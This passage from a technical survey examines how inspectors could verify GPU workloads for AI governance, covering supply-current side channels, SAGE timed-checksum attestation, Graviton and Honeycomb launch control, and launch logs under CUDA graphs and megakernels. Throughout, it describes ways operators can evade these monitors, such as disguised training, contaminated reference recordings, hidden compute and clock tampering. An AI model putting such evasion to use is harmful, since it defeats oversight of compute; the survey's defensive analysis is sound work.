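They then tried to disguise training over five rounds, for instance by changing its timing or mixing it with other work, and improved the classifier after each round. The classifier's average accuracy was 95.2% on types of disguise it had not seen before, but it detected only 43–87% of disguises designed with knowledge of an earlier version. Training spread over several GPUs was easier to recognise, and the classifier detected at least 99.6% of it.

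These results apply only if the readings are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari say a hostile operator could return false values. They call for hardware that protects the readings, signs them and ties them to a fresh challenge, and for secure boot of the monitoring software.

### Measuring the current from outside

An inspector can avoid relying on the operator's software by measuring the current a GPU draws. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of an H200. They sampled the current ten million times a second and recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen.

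Training was easiest to recognise when the GPU updated the model's weights. The researchers recorded another 680 traces in which they disguised training in four ways, which made it 28–69% slower. The classifier caught at least 99% of the traces for three disguises it had not seen before, but only 48–88% for the fourth. Adding a rule that checks for the weight update raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98%.

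*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) uses a method closer to ShadowScope's. The operator declares what the GPU will run, and the inspector records the current during that work. A model fitted only to those recordings then flags everything else. The model needs no examples of AI training, so the inspector does not have to predict how an operator might hide it.

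In 23.4 hours of recordings from an H200, this check flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor that raised an alarm when three of five successive windows looked wrong. The monitor caught all 188 periods of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

That false-alarm rate is less certain than it sounds because the GPU was busy for only about half an hour of the 8.8 hours. The monitor raised no false alarms during inference, but the true rate for inference could still be as high as 6.3 an hour. The experiment also used a single small model on one GPU, and the disguises were not adapted to the monitor.

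Kimpson's most relevant result for ShadowScope is that contaminated reference recordings can hide training from the monitor. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed the hidden training that most resembled the declared work and gave no sign of a problem. When the reference instead lacked one type of declared work, the monitor usually raised constant alarms, which would alert the inspector. A dishonest operator might contaminate the recordings if the inspector did not control how they were made. ShadowScope also learns from trusted runs, so a hijacked kernel among them could have a similar effect.

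References also go out of date. Kimpson found that a monitor using a reference from a single session wrongly flagged 29% of the same work on other days. Recording the reference over several days solved this in the experiment. Kimpson also recommends regularly testing the monitor with work it should flag, because a lack of alarms does not show that the monitor is working.

### How much work a power reading can hide

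Recognising a workload is different from measuring how much computation took place. Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy is hard to hide because training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) show in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that an operator still has more room to hide computation than this suggests. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values and the chip's voltage, so an inspector who sees only the total power cannot tell a few high-energy operations from many low-energy ones.

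Suppose that the operator declares C operations and that each could plausibly use between r_low and r_high joules. If the operator runs them as cheaply as possible, the inspector still has to accept a total based on r_high. The operator can spend the difference on hidden work. If each hidden operation uses at least r_hidden joules, their number is limited to

C_hidden ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × C + ΔE] / r_hidden,

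where ΔE is the uncertainty about energy for other purposes, such as cooling. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

Kimpson and colleagues used measurements on A100s to calculate that hidden work could use at most 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The limit can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster number format. It assumes the worst value for every unknown at once, which may be impossible in practice, but an actual schedule could hide at least 0.41 times the declared capacity. With the most additional checks, such as letting the inspector rerun the declared work under the same conditions, the limit fell to 0.059. In a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, that would still be the capacity of 590 GPUs.

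Supply current is therefore better at revealing what kind of work is running than how much. It cannot identify individual kernels or show that they ran correctly. Its advantage over counters is that the operator cannot easily forge it, and it should also work in confidential mode. But the inspector needs physical access to the GPUs and a way to protect the probes.

An inspector without such access could give the GPU a task and time the answer. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) examines this approach for cases where neither the host nor the GPU is trustworthy. The tasks include calculations whose steps must run one after another, calculations that need a lot of memory, and large matrix multiplications. If the GPU is busy with something else, the answer may arrive late.

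## SAGE, a timed checksum run on the GPU

A verifier can also check which code a GPU is running by timing its answer, a method called timing-based attestation. The verifier sends the machine a small program that computes a checksum of its own code and is designed to run as fast as the hardware allows. If an attacker changes the code, the checksum comes out wrong. The attacker can add instructions to compute the correct checksum, but then the answer arrives late. Unlike NVIDIA's signed report, this method needs no secret key inside the chip.

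Timed checksums were first used on CPUs. An early system, SWATT, checked the memory of embedded devices, and another, Pioneer, checked code on a Pentium 4. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a GPU, NVIDIA's A100, apparently for the first time.

### From the challenge to the user's kernel

SAGE's verifier runs on the same machine as the GPU, in an enclave that Intel's SGX technology isolates from the operating system. An outside party can attest the enclave remotely. The GPU runs the verification function, which contains the checksum code and the code that later starts the user's kernel. A session goes as follows:

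1. The enclave loads the verification function into a 524,288-byte buffer in GPU memory. Pseudo-random values fill the rest of the buffer.
2. The enclave notes the time and sends a random challenge for each SM. The threads on that SM derive their starting values from it.
3. In each pass of a loop, every thread reads a word from the buffer and adds it to a running checksum. The checksum so far determines which word comes next.
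4. The loop overwrites part of one of its own instructions with a value from the checksum, then executes that instruction.
5. At the end, the GPU adds up the threads' checksums by warp, by block and finally across the grid, which gives a single 32-bit value.
6. The enclave computes the same checksum itself. It accepts the GPU's answer only if the values match and the answer arrived before a threshold.
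7. The enclave and the GPU agree on a secret key.
8. The verification function checks the user's kernel against a hash and starts it. It ignores commands that do not prove knowledge of the key.

The unpredictable reads in step 3 protect against an attacker who changes part of the code but keeps a clean copy to read from. The attacker cannot predict which reads will hit a changed word, so the altered code must check every read, which slows every pass.

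Step 4 protects against the memory copy attack, in which the attacker leaves the original function in the buffer, where the checksum reads it as data, and executes an altered copy from somewhere else. In the genuine function, one instruction adds a shifted version of the checksum to the checksum itself, and the size of the shift changes in every pass. An attacker with two copies of the function has to write the new shift into both, which again takes time.

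The key exchange in step 7 uses Diffie–Hellman, like NVIDIA's confidential mode, but here the GPU has no certificate. SAGE uses the checksum c as a short-lived password instead, because only the genuine function can compute it by the deadline. The GPU picks a random number r, computes w₀ = H(c ‖ r) and hashes the result twice more to get w₂. It sends w₂ by the deadline, with an authentication code keyed with c. Later it reveals the earlier values in the chain, which authenticate its half of the Diffie–Hellman exchange. Nobody could make these values up afterwards, because they must hash to w₂. Ivanov and colleagues proved the protocol secure with Tamarin, a protocol-checking tool, but the proof assumes that the checksum works as a short-lived secret.

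### Filling the whole GPU

If the checksum left the GPU partly idle, an attacker's instructions could run in the gaps without delaying the answer. SAGE therefore runs 2,048 threads on each of the A100's 108 SMs and gives each thread 32 registers, which uses all 65,536 registers on each SM. Code that needs more registers has to keep values in shared memory, where the delay is about 30 clock cycles instead of four.

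A read from the GPU's main memory takes 250 to 500 cycles. While the threads wait, they do extra arithmetic that also affects the checksum. With 64 warps sharing an SM's four issue slots per cycle, each useful instruction in a warp can hide up to 15 cycles of waiting. Hiding a 250-cycle wait therefore takes at least 17 useful instructions, and SAGE's main loop has 428.

NVIDIA's compiler does not give programmers this much control, and the company publishes little about SASS. Ivanov and colleagues worked out the instruction format by running sample code through NVIDIA's disassembler. Each instruction contains scheduling information, such as how many cycles to wait before the next one. The researchers wrote their own generator for these instructions and used its output to replace the checksum code in the compiled program.

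SAGE's version was about 230% faster than the same checksum written in PTX and compiled with full optimisation. If SAGE had used the compiled version, an attacker with hand-written SASS could have finished in less than a third of the expected time and used the rest for other work.

### Results on an A100

Ivanov and colleagues tested three versions of the checksum, and repeated the first with an added instruction that does nothing:

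| Version | Instructions in main loop | Time on GPU | Share of peak speed | Time to check on an Intel CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No self-modifying code | 428 | 0.4941 s | 99% | 102 s |
| Same, with one added instruction | 429 | 0.4977 s | 98% | 102 s |
| Self-modifying code | 8,342 | 0.1309 s | 75% | 47 s |
| Self-modifying code and an inner loop | 8,342 | 12.40 s | 100% | 2,337 s |

The first two ran 100,000 passes of the main loop, and the others ran 1,000. A faster AMD server checked the answers in about a fifth of the time, but AMD processors do not support SGX.

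Over 100 honest runs of the first version, the running time had a standard deviation of 0.9 milliseconds. The researchers set the threshold 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 0.4964 seconds. They expect about 0.5% of honest runs to exceed it, in which case the verifier starts again. The added instruction delayed the answer by 3.6 milliseconds on average, or 0.7%. The fastest tampered run took 0.4966 seconds, 0.2 milliseconds over the threshold.

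A test of 100 runs cannot establish Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that an attacker cannot add even one instruction without detection. As with ShadowScope's false alarms, the true rate could still be about 3%, here meaning the share of tampered runs whose checksum arrives in time.

Repetition can make the verdict more reliable. The average delay is four times the noise, 3.6 milliseconds against 0.9. Suppose that the verifier averages several runs and puts the threshold halfway, 1.8 milliseconds from each average. Suppose also that honest and tampered runs vary equally and follow a normal distribution:

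| Runs averaged | Noise in the average | Chance of misjudging an honest or a tampered GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 ms | 2.3% |
| 4 | 0.45 ms | 0.003% |
| 9 | 0.30 ms | one in a billion |

Averaging over more runs reduces the noise by a factor of the square root of the number of runs and leaves the delay unchanged. It does not remove a lasting shift, such as the slowdown when the GPU gets hot and lowers its clock speed. Checking nine answers would also take the Intel CPU about 15 minutes, although the enclave could compute the expected answers in advance because it chooses the challenges.

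Restarting the check after each late answer gives the attacker another chance to pass. If 3% of tampered runs finish in time, an attacker with ten attempts has a 26% chance of passing at least once. The verifier should therefore count late answers or limit the number of attempts.

### The cost of self-modifying code

The researchers added their test instruction only to the version without self-modifying code. That version has no protection against the memory copy attack.

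The self-modifying version should stop that attack, but it leaves more room for added instructions. The A100 keeps recently used instructions in a cache and does not update them when the copy in memory changes. The only way the researchers found to refresh the cache was to make the loop too big for it, which took 8,342 instructions. The SMs then often wait for instructions, so a quarter of the GPU's capacity goes unused. An added instruction would also make up a much smaller share of the loop. If it took no longer than an average instruction, it would delay the answer by only 16 microseconds. The researchers do not report the noise or a tampering test for this version.

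The inner loop keeps the GPU fully busy again, but the Intel CPU then takes 39 minutes to check one answer, which the researchers consider impractical. They think NVIDIA could solve the problem by adding an instruction that clears the instruction cache, since the GPU already has a similar one for data. SAGE has not yet demonstrated protection against both attacks at a practical speed.

### What a correct answer proves

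If the timing argument holds, a correct answer that arrives on time proves that the unmodified verification function was running and using the whole GPU. The function then starts the expected kernel from a clean state. The checksum covers only half a megabyte of the A100's 40 GB of memory, so it does not prove that the rest is free of malicious code or data.

Once the kernel is running, its integrity depends on the protected environment rather than timing. The key stops the host from sending its own commands to the verification function, and sequence numbers stop it from resending old ones. The function also reserves memory from within the GPU, and CUDA's ordinary functions on the CPU cannot access that memory.

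SAGE does not record the path a kernel takes as it runs, so malicious input could still hijack a buggy kernel after a clean start. The enclave could sign a list of the kernels it requested, to serve as a launch record, but the list would not include anything the GPU ran before or after the session.

Another kernel could run alongside the user's if the GPU had room for it, so Ivanov and colleagues require users to write kernels that fill the GPU. Many ordinary kernels, including the matrix kernels that Siavashi and colleagues measured, don't have enough threads to do this, although such kernels may use up the registers instead.

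The checksum adds a lot of time to short jobs. In the 2022 preprint of *SAGE*, Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues multiplied two 6,400 × 6,400 matrices at normal speed, but the checksum beforehand took 3.5 times as long as the multiplication. For 320 × 320 matrices, it took about 15,000 times as long. The verifier has to repeat the checksum for each new session.

Within a session, the overhead is much lower. In the published version, SAGE added less than 5% overhead to kernels that ran for more than 14.24 milliseconds. Data also needs an extra copy inside the GPU, which takes about 2.2 milliseconds per gigabyte. Slides by Ivanov and colleagues report a total overhead below 13% for a small neural network. The published measurements exclude the time to encrypt and decrypt data.

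### Who controls the clock and the hardware

The *AsiaCCS Attestation Tutorial v7* lists general limits of timing-based attestation. The verifier must know the exact hardware, it is hard to prove that no faster checksum exists, and the machine must not get outside help during the test. All these limits apply to SAGE, which also depends on an accurate clock.

Ivanov and colleagues assume an attacker who controls all the software on the host but cannot change the hardware. They trust the GPU and its firmware, and expect the user or a trusted cloud provider to manage the machine. SAGE therefore does not protect against an operator who tampers with the hardware. The researchers also assume that the attacker cannot use undocumented GPU features, and leave it to the manufacturer to ensure this.

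It is less clear whether the GPU driver must be trusted. The preprint and the slides count the driver and the CUDA runtime as trusted, because both run outside the enclave. The published paper leaves them off its list of trusted components, although it assumes an attacker who can change the operating system in which the driver runs. A malicious driver might be able to read or change the protected memory, since CUDA's rules restrict programs and not the driver that manages GPU memory.

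An attacker with that much control could also interfere with the enclave's clock. Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2025) explain in *TriHaRd* that SGX does not protect the CPU's time counter. The operating system can change the counter whenever it interrupts an enclave, and a hypervisor can shift or scale the values the enclave reads. The attacker would only have to slow the clock by less than 1% for half a second to hide the added instruction. The SAGE paper does not describe a defence against this.

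Bettinger and colleagues propose that enclaves on several machines compare their clocks with each other and with an outside time server. These comparisons keep clock drift within about 15 microseconds per second, far less than the 3.6 milliseconds an attacker would need to hide. But the method works only if the attacker controls fewer than half the machines, and a cloud provider may control them all. A confidential virtual machine could be a better place for the verifier, because Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP have protections against a hypervisor that tampers with the time counter.

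The GPU's clock can cause the same problem. At the A100's normal speed of about 1.4 GHz, a 10 MHz increase would offset the time taken by the added instruction. Ivanov and colleagues write that software cannot alter the hardware configuration, but NVIDIA's management tools let an administrator change the clock speed. The verifier would have to set its time threshold for the highest clock speed the GPU can reach.

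An attacker could also send the challenge to a faster GPU. If that GPU is in the same machine, SAGE can prevent this by attesting the machine's fastest GPU first and keeping it under control while attesting the others. For a GPU elsewhere, SAGE relies on the network delay being longer than the time saved. A remote GPU that is 10% faster would finish 45 milliseconds early, more than enough time to send the answer across a data centre. The researchers suggest shortening the test until the network delay exceeds the time saved. With 1,000 passes instead of 100,000, the remote GPU would save only 0.45 milliseconds, but an added instruction would then delay the result by just 36 microseconds, which is harder to distinguish from noise.

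### Whether a faster checksum exists

In the preprint, Ivanov and colleagues argued that nobody could optimise the checksum further because it already ran at the GPU's peak speed. But a fully busy GPU may still be doing unnecessary work. For example, some steps in the filler arithmetic add a number to a left-shifted copy of itself. This multiplies the number by 9 when the shift is three places and by 33 when it is five. An attacker could replace both steps with a single multiplication by 297.

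SAGE also uses right shifts, which discard bits and so prevent this shortcut if they come between the left shifts. However, the pattern on the researchers' slides applies two left shifts in a row to one register, though the slide may simplify the real code. The published paper acknowledges that shortcuts may exist, and its design breaks up long sequences with memory reads to make the shortcuts less useful.

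The paper also points to a method by Gligor and Woo that can prove a minimum running time. Doku and Dinda (2025), in *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS*, built a system on this method for a small Arm board. It treats the d + 1 words of memory v₀ to v_d as the coefficients of a polynomial and computes

H(v) = Σ (vᵢ ⊕ sᵢ) · xⁱ mod p,

where p is a prime, x is a random number, and the values sᵢ come from k other random numbers. In Gligor and Woo's model of a computer, any program that gets the right answer needs at least (6k − 4) × 6d clock cycles and k + 22 words of memory, except with a probability of at most 3/p.

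The prototype checked 192 KB of memory in about ten seconds and could detect a single hidden instruction. A separate microcontroller measured the time, so malware on the board could not change the clock. Doku and Dinda note that the bounds hold for the model but that real hardware may behave differently. Ivanov and colleagues leave a GPU version to future work.

### Attacks and later work

Earlier timing schemes have proved vulnerable. Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues (2009) broke SWATT and another family of schemes on ordinary wireless sensors. They also described two general attacks, one that used code reuse to hide malicious software and one that compressed the original code to make room for malicious software.

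There seems to be no published attack on SAGE itself, but few people may have tried, so this is weak evidence that it is secure. According to the notes in the code repository, spcl's *SAGE*, the software needs an A100 and CUDA 11. With CUDA 12 it may hang or produce unexpected run times, a serious problem for a test that relies on timing. The SGX part only demonstrates how to build the enclave program. The software index ecosyste.ms lists the last change to the code as June 2023.

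There also appears to be no version of SAGE for Hopper or Blackwell. Each would need new hand-tuned SASS and new timing measurements. More recent work has used timing on these GPUs to answer other questions.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes a program that checks which chip a customer has rented by timing how long each SM takes to read different parts of the GPU's memory. On an H200, the SMs fall into two groups of 66, and reads across the divide take 31 cycles longer. On a B200, there are two groups of 74 and the difference is 30 cycles. These timings could help test SAGE's assumption that the verifier knows the GPU model. They do not identify the code or firmware on the GPU, and a host that can alter the program's output might be able to return stored measurements.

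*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* cites SAGE but addresses an easier problem. In one test, the verifier stores 60 GB of random data in an H100's memory and later asks for a hash that depends on it. If the operator has moved the data to the host's memory to make room for a large model, the answer arrives more than 350 milliseconds late, which is about 100 times the delay SAGE has to detect. The study gives no false-alarm or detection rates and states that its measurements do not prove correct execution.

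## Graviton and Honeycomb, which control what is launched

Software on the CPU starts a kernel by putting a command in a queue. A trusted component at that point could reject unapproved kernels and record the ones it allows, without tracing what happens inside them. Two research systems, Graviton and Honeycomb, control the launch path in this way, and both assume that the host is hostile. Graviton requires changes to the GPU, while Honeycomb uses software on the CPU.

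### Graviton's authenticated commands

A GPU's command processor fetches commands from the queues and passes them to the hardware that computes and copies data. On an ordinary GPU, it accepts whatever the driver submits. The driver also controls the page tables, so a compromised driver can give one program access to another's data.

Volos, Vaswani and Bruno (2018), in *Graviton*, proposed a command processor that protects programs from the driver:

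1. The manufacturer burns a secret key into the chip. At each boot, the GPU creates an attestation key and signs it with the secret key.
2. The customer's software, which runs in a trusted execution environment on the CPU, requests a protected channel and sends its public key.
3. The command processor creates a channel key, encrypts it with that public key and returns it in a signed report. The report also gives the firmware version and shows whether debugging is on.
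4. From then on, the command processor accepts commands on this channel only if they carry a valid authentication code made with the channel key. A counter exposes any command that the host drops, repeats or reorders.
5. The driver still chooses where to put data in GPU memory, but only the command processor can change the page tables. It keeps a record of who owns each page and does not map a protected page into anyone else's program.

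The ownership record takes 8 bytes per 4 KB page, about 0.2% of the GPU's memory. The cores that run kernels are unchanged.

Graviton can also hash a chosen range of GPU memory. The customer's software first uses this hash to check a small decryption kernel, which must arrive unencrypted because the GPU has no decryption code yet. Once the hash matches, the software sends all other code and data encrypted, and the kernel decrypts them inside the GPU.

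NVIDIA's signed report has no such hash of the loaded kernels. Graviton's software could hash the kernels again after a run to check whether an attacker had overwritten any code. But the command processor authenticates the result only with the shared channel key, so an outside verifier would again need a signature made with the attestation key.

Nobody could reprogram the command processors of the time, so Volos and colleagues emulated the design on a GTX Titan Black graphics card. They translated each new command into existing commands that interrupted the CPU, where software did the work of the missing hardware. The overhead was 17% for training an image classifier, 33% for training a second neural network and 26% for a program that prices stock options.

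The 17% figure assumes that the GPU has a hardware engine for decrypting commands. Without one, training the classifier took 53% longer than normal, mostly because the program launches many short kernels. Each protected launch took 9.2 microseconds. Decryption in software took three of those, and a hardware engine would reduce that to about 0.03 microseconds. Launch overhead hardly affected the option-pricing program because it runs one long kernel per batch.

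Graviton does not restrict what a kernel does once it starts. A crafted input could still overflow a buffer and redirect a return, as in the attack by Guo and colleagues.

### Honeycomb's monitors and validator

*Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) checks the kernels themselves and runs on an existing GPU, AMD's RX 6900 XT. The customer's program and the GPU driver run in separate confidential virtual machines. Each machine contains a small security monitor with more privileges than its operating system.

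The monitor on the customer's side handles every request to load or launch a kernel or transfer data. The monitor beneath the driver checks the driver's access to the GPU and keeps each application's memory separate. AMD has not published how this GPU should start up, so the researchers recorded a normal start and read the driver's source code to find the permitted steps. While doing so, they found five security bugs in the driver, which its developers have since fixed.

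When a program loads a kernel, a validator disassembles the machine code and tries to prove three properties for every possible execution:

- The kernel never reads a register that has no defined value.
- Every memory access stays within the region where the kernel may make it.
- Every branch leads to the start of a basic block in the kernel.

Honeycomb's validator rejects indirect branches and self-modifying code. A developer can replace an indirect branch with a series of direct ones. Returns are also indirect branches, so the compiler would presumably have to copy called functions into the kernel. An attacker would then have no return address or function pointer to corrupt. Honeycomb also keeps the code in memory that the kernel cannot write to.

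### A bounds check on a simple kernel

One of the examples by Mai and colleagues fills an array with a value b. Each thread writes one four-byte number:

```
1  t = block * 256 + thread
2  if t < n, store b at address base + 4 * t
```

The program chooses `base`, the start of the array, only when it launches the kernel. The developer therefore states preconditions that the launch must satisfy. Here the grid has at most 128 blocks of exactly 256 threads, and

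base < top − 131,076,

where top is the end of the region that the kernel may write to. The region begins at address 0.

The validator derives a formula for the address on line 2:

address = base + 4 × (256 × block + thread)

The address grows with both the block number and the thread number, so it is highest for thread 255 of block 127:

base + 4 × (256 × 127 + 255) = base + 131,068

The number stored there takes up four bytes, the last at base + 131,071, which is below top − 5 by the precondition. The lowest possible address is `base`, which cannot be negative. Therefore, no thread can write outside the region.

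The validator ignores the conditions that lead to an instruction, so the proof does not use the comparison with n and holds for any n, including a wrong one.

At launch, the monitor only has to compare the actual arguments with the preconditions. If the program specifies 129 blocks, or puts `base` too close to the end of the region, the monitor does not queue the kernel. A matrix multiplication needs 41 of these comparisons, which take about 0.04 microseconds.

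This method works when addresses follow a regular pattern. It fails for an access such as `a[b[i]]`, where the address depends on a value in memory. The developer then has to add a check that runs inside the kernel.

### How many kernels passed, and at what cost

Mai and colleagues ported 149 kernels from 23 applications: 19 scientific programs, an edge detector, an image classifier, the language model BERT and the training of a small GPT model. All the kernels passed validation, although some needed changes first. Thirteen applications needed no added checks, but the researchers had to rewrite code in at least two of those. In one, the compiler had turned a subtraction into an instruction that the validator could not interpret.

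The 23 applications contain 11,332 memory instructions and needed 107 added checks in total. The GPT training program needed 44 of them, for sorting kernels that take up less than 0.02% of its running time.

| Measurement | Ordinary system | Honeycomb |
|---|---|---|
| Running time, 23 applications | 1 | 0.89 to 1.27 |
| Running time, BERT | 1 | 1.02 |
| Launching an empty kernel | 13.15 µs | 25.06 µs |
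| Fastest copying between CPU and GPU | 10.63 GB/s | 2.20 GB/s |
| Validating one kernel | – | up to about 30 ms |
| Trusted software | 1.9 million lines | about 82,000 lines |

Mai and colleagues describe Honeycomb's trusted computing base as 18 times smaller than Linux alone. It is about 23 times smaller than Linux and AMD's GPU libraries together, which is the comparison in the table. These counts leave out the GPU's firmware, which Honeycomb also has to trust. The prototype did not yet run the driver's virtual machine in confidential mode, so it does not demonstrate the full protection against a hostile host.

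Validation needs no reference hash, so it could help with kernels compiled at run time. WarpGuard has no graph for such a kernel, but Honeycomb could check one in milliseconds. Someone would still have to supply the kernel's preconditions. Each matrix-multiplication kernel needed about 30, which the researchers generated with a script. They found it harder to make frameworks such as PyTorch use the validated kernels, and had to patch the software that loads kernels.

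### What a proof can replace

Honeycomb's proof covers every path through a kernel, not just the one a trace shows, so a verifier does not need a trace to know that the kernel stayed within its memory. The proof also prevents violations, which a trace can only reveal afterwards.

The proof does not cover other properties. If someone replaced the multiplication in the matrix–vector kernel with an addition, the kernel would access the same addresses and pass validation. A version that stopped the loop early would pass too. The writable region holds all of an application's data, so a buggy kernel could still overflow from a user's input into the model's weights.

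A hash of the kernel would expose either change to its code. A trace would then add little for a regular kernel, because the kernel's arguments determine its execution path and Honeycomb rules out jumps that the code does not contain. A trace would add more for kernels whose path depends on their data.

### The size of a launch log

Graviton and Honeycomb do not keep a launch log, but both have a component that handles every launch from the CPU. Honeycomb's monitor would suit a third party that distrusts the customer. It runs inside the customer's virtual machine, but the customer's program cannot change it, and the CPU's signed report covers it. If the monitor kept a log, the customer could not delete entries from it. Building such a monitor for NVIDIA's GPUs would be harder because much of the launch path is closed.

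Suppose that each entry has 128 bytes:

| Field | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Hash of the kernel | 32 |
| Hash of its arguments | 32 |
| Grid and block dimensions | 24 |
| Place of the launch in the CPU program, as Lindenmeier and colleagues record it | 8 |
| Counter and time | 16 |
| Queue number and spare space | 16 |

The number of launches depends on the workload. A language model generates text in steps, and each step usually adds one token (a word or part of a word) to every request in the batch. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports about 323 kernels per step for Llama-3.1-8B. In *ForgeMegakernel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured 6.4 milliseconds per step for the same model on an H100 with four requests at once. Together, these figures give about 50,000 kernels per second. The two studies used different software, but Li and colleagues report a similar range of 280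 to 448 launches per token for current systems.

| Record for one H100 | Data rate | One day |
|---|---|---|
| Launch log, 50,000 entries per second | 6.4 MB/s | 0.55 TB |
| Branch trace, 1 bit per branch | 2.8 GB/s | 242 TB |
| Branch trace, 16 bytes per branch | 360 GB/s | 31 PB |

The launch log is more than 400 times smaller than the most compact trace. *TaxBreak* (Vellaisamy, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) found that mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, launch 8 to 11 times as many kernels per token as other models. Even 11 times the assumed launch rate would produce only about 70 MB/s of log data.

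The log's keeper could maintain a running hash of the entries, as C-FLAT does for paths, and sign the latest value together with the verifier's challenge instead of signing every entry. A single hash of all warps is useless because their order varies, but launches in a single queue have a fixed order. A program with several queues would need one hash per queue.

However, Honeycomb could be too slow to check 50,000 launches per second individually. That rate leaves 20 microseconds per launch, and launching an empty kernel took 25. Inference engines, the programs that serve language models, avoid this kind of delay by launching many kernels with one request.

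### Recorded graphs

A CUDA graph is a recorded sequence of GPU operations that the CPU can start with a single call. The design document *CUDA Graphs* describes the default setting in vLLM, a widely used inference engine. When every request in a batch is generating text, one graph covers the whole step. For other batches, including those that process new prompts, vLLM uses several smaller graphs and usually launches the attention kernels between them separately.

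SGLang, another popular engine, has similar defaults, according to LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026). It uses full graphs for generating text and broken-up graphs for processing prompts. LMSYS warns that a captured graph "replays as an opaque unit", which makes it hard to inspect.

A log that records only calls from the CPU then has one entry for each step of Llama-3.1-8B instead of 323. *Beneath the Tokens* (Sah, 2026) gives an example from vLLM on an A10G, a smaller data-centre GPU. In one run, the profiler listed 13,779 individual kernel launches and 405 replays of the main graph. The individual kernels took up about 28% of the time between replays. The rest of that time went to work inside the graph, apart from any idle time.

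The log could include the missing detail by recording the graph's contents once, when the engine creates the graph, and a hash of the graph in each later entry. It would also need a new entry whenever software changed the graph. The log still would not identify the input, because the engine puts new data in the same buffers before each replay. Hashing the arguments would not help, since the buffer addresses stay the same.

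Recording on the GPU would avoid the problem. A graph removes work only from the CPU, and Li and colleagues point out that the GPU still starts and finishes every kernel separately. A modified command processor like Graviton's might be able to log all 323 kernels, and AMD's thread trace can already record when each wave starts.

A verifier could instead ask the operator to turn graphs off, which both engines allow. In an LMSYS test that processed prompts with a large model on four GB300 GPUs, SGLang took 1.7 times as long without graphs as with its default setting.

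### Kernels that launch kernels

A CUDA kernel can also launch other kernels from the GPU. For example, a simulation might launch extra work for the areas where it needs more precision. The CPU launches only the first kernel, so a log kept on the CPU has no entry for the others. A verifier with the first kernel's code might be able to list the kernels that code could launch, but not tell how many launches took place.

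Graviton authenticates commands that come from the CPU. It leaves "dynamic thread creation", which probably includes kernel launches from the GPU itself, to future work. Honeycomb appears to prevent these launches on its AMD card, because only the monitor can access the command queues and a validated kernel cannot write outside its own region. This keeps the log complete, but programs that depend on such launches would not work.

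### A whole model in one kernel

A persistent kernel stays on the GPU's SMs and works through many tasks without returning control to the CPU. Researchers call one that contains an entire model a megakernel. The kernels that Li and colleagues generated run a complete text-generation step in one launch. In the SGLang engine, they were 1.03 to 1.28 times as fast as the usual method, so operators have a reason to adopt them. Each was built for a particular model, batch size and maximum text length, so a verifier would need a separate reference for each kernel.

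| How the engine runs one step of Llama-3.1-8B | Log entries per step | Log size per second | What the kernel or graph hash identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate launches | 323 | 6.4 MB | each kernel |
| One recorded graph | 1 | 20 KB | a list of kernels, if the log recorded it |
| One megakernel | 1 | 20 KB | the megakernel's code |

The last hash may not identify the computation. In the design used by Li and colleagues, the CPU prepares a list of instructions for each SM, such as a normalisation or part of a matrix multiplication, and an interpreter in the megakernel carries them out. A hash of the interpreter does not cover these instructions. The log would also need a hash of the instruction lists, and Honeycomb would have to keep the lists in memory that the kernel cannot change.

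A branch trace would be more useful here than for an ordinary matrix kernel, because the interpreter's branches show which type of instruction each SM executed. A verifier would still have to ignore the polling loops in which SMs wait for each other's results.

The same fusion hides intermediate results. Separate kernels pass them through GPU memory, where other software can read them, but a megakernel mostly keeps them in registers and the SM's shared memory. Li and colleagues could still check one kind of intermediate result, the values each layer stores for later tokens. A verifier could hash these values as checkpoints inside the launch, but it would need the correct values to compare them with.

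Checking the instruction lists in advance has the same limits as Honeycomb's proofs. *AutoMegaKernel* (2026) describes a system that checks a megakernel's schedule before the kernel runs, to ensure its parts wait for each other correctly. Li and colleagues found that a schedule free of such timing errors does not guarantee the right result, because five kernels with such schedules had mistakes in the step that encodes each token's position.

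Megakernels can also send data to other GPUs without the CPU starting the transfer, as *Eliminating Hidden Serialization in Multi-Node Megakernel Communication* (2026) describes. One earlier system of this kind replaced the 260 to 550 kernels of a mixture-of-experts layer with a single kernel. A log on the CPU would miss both the separate steps and the transfers between them.
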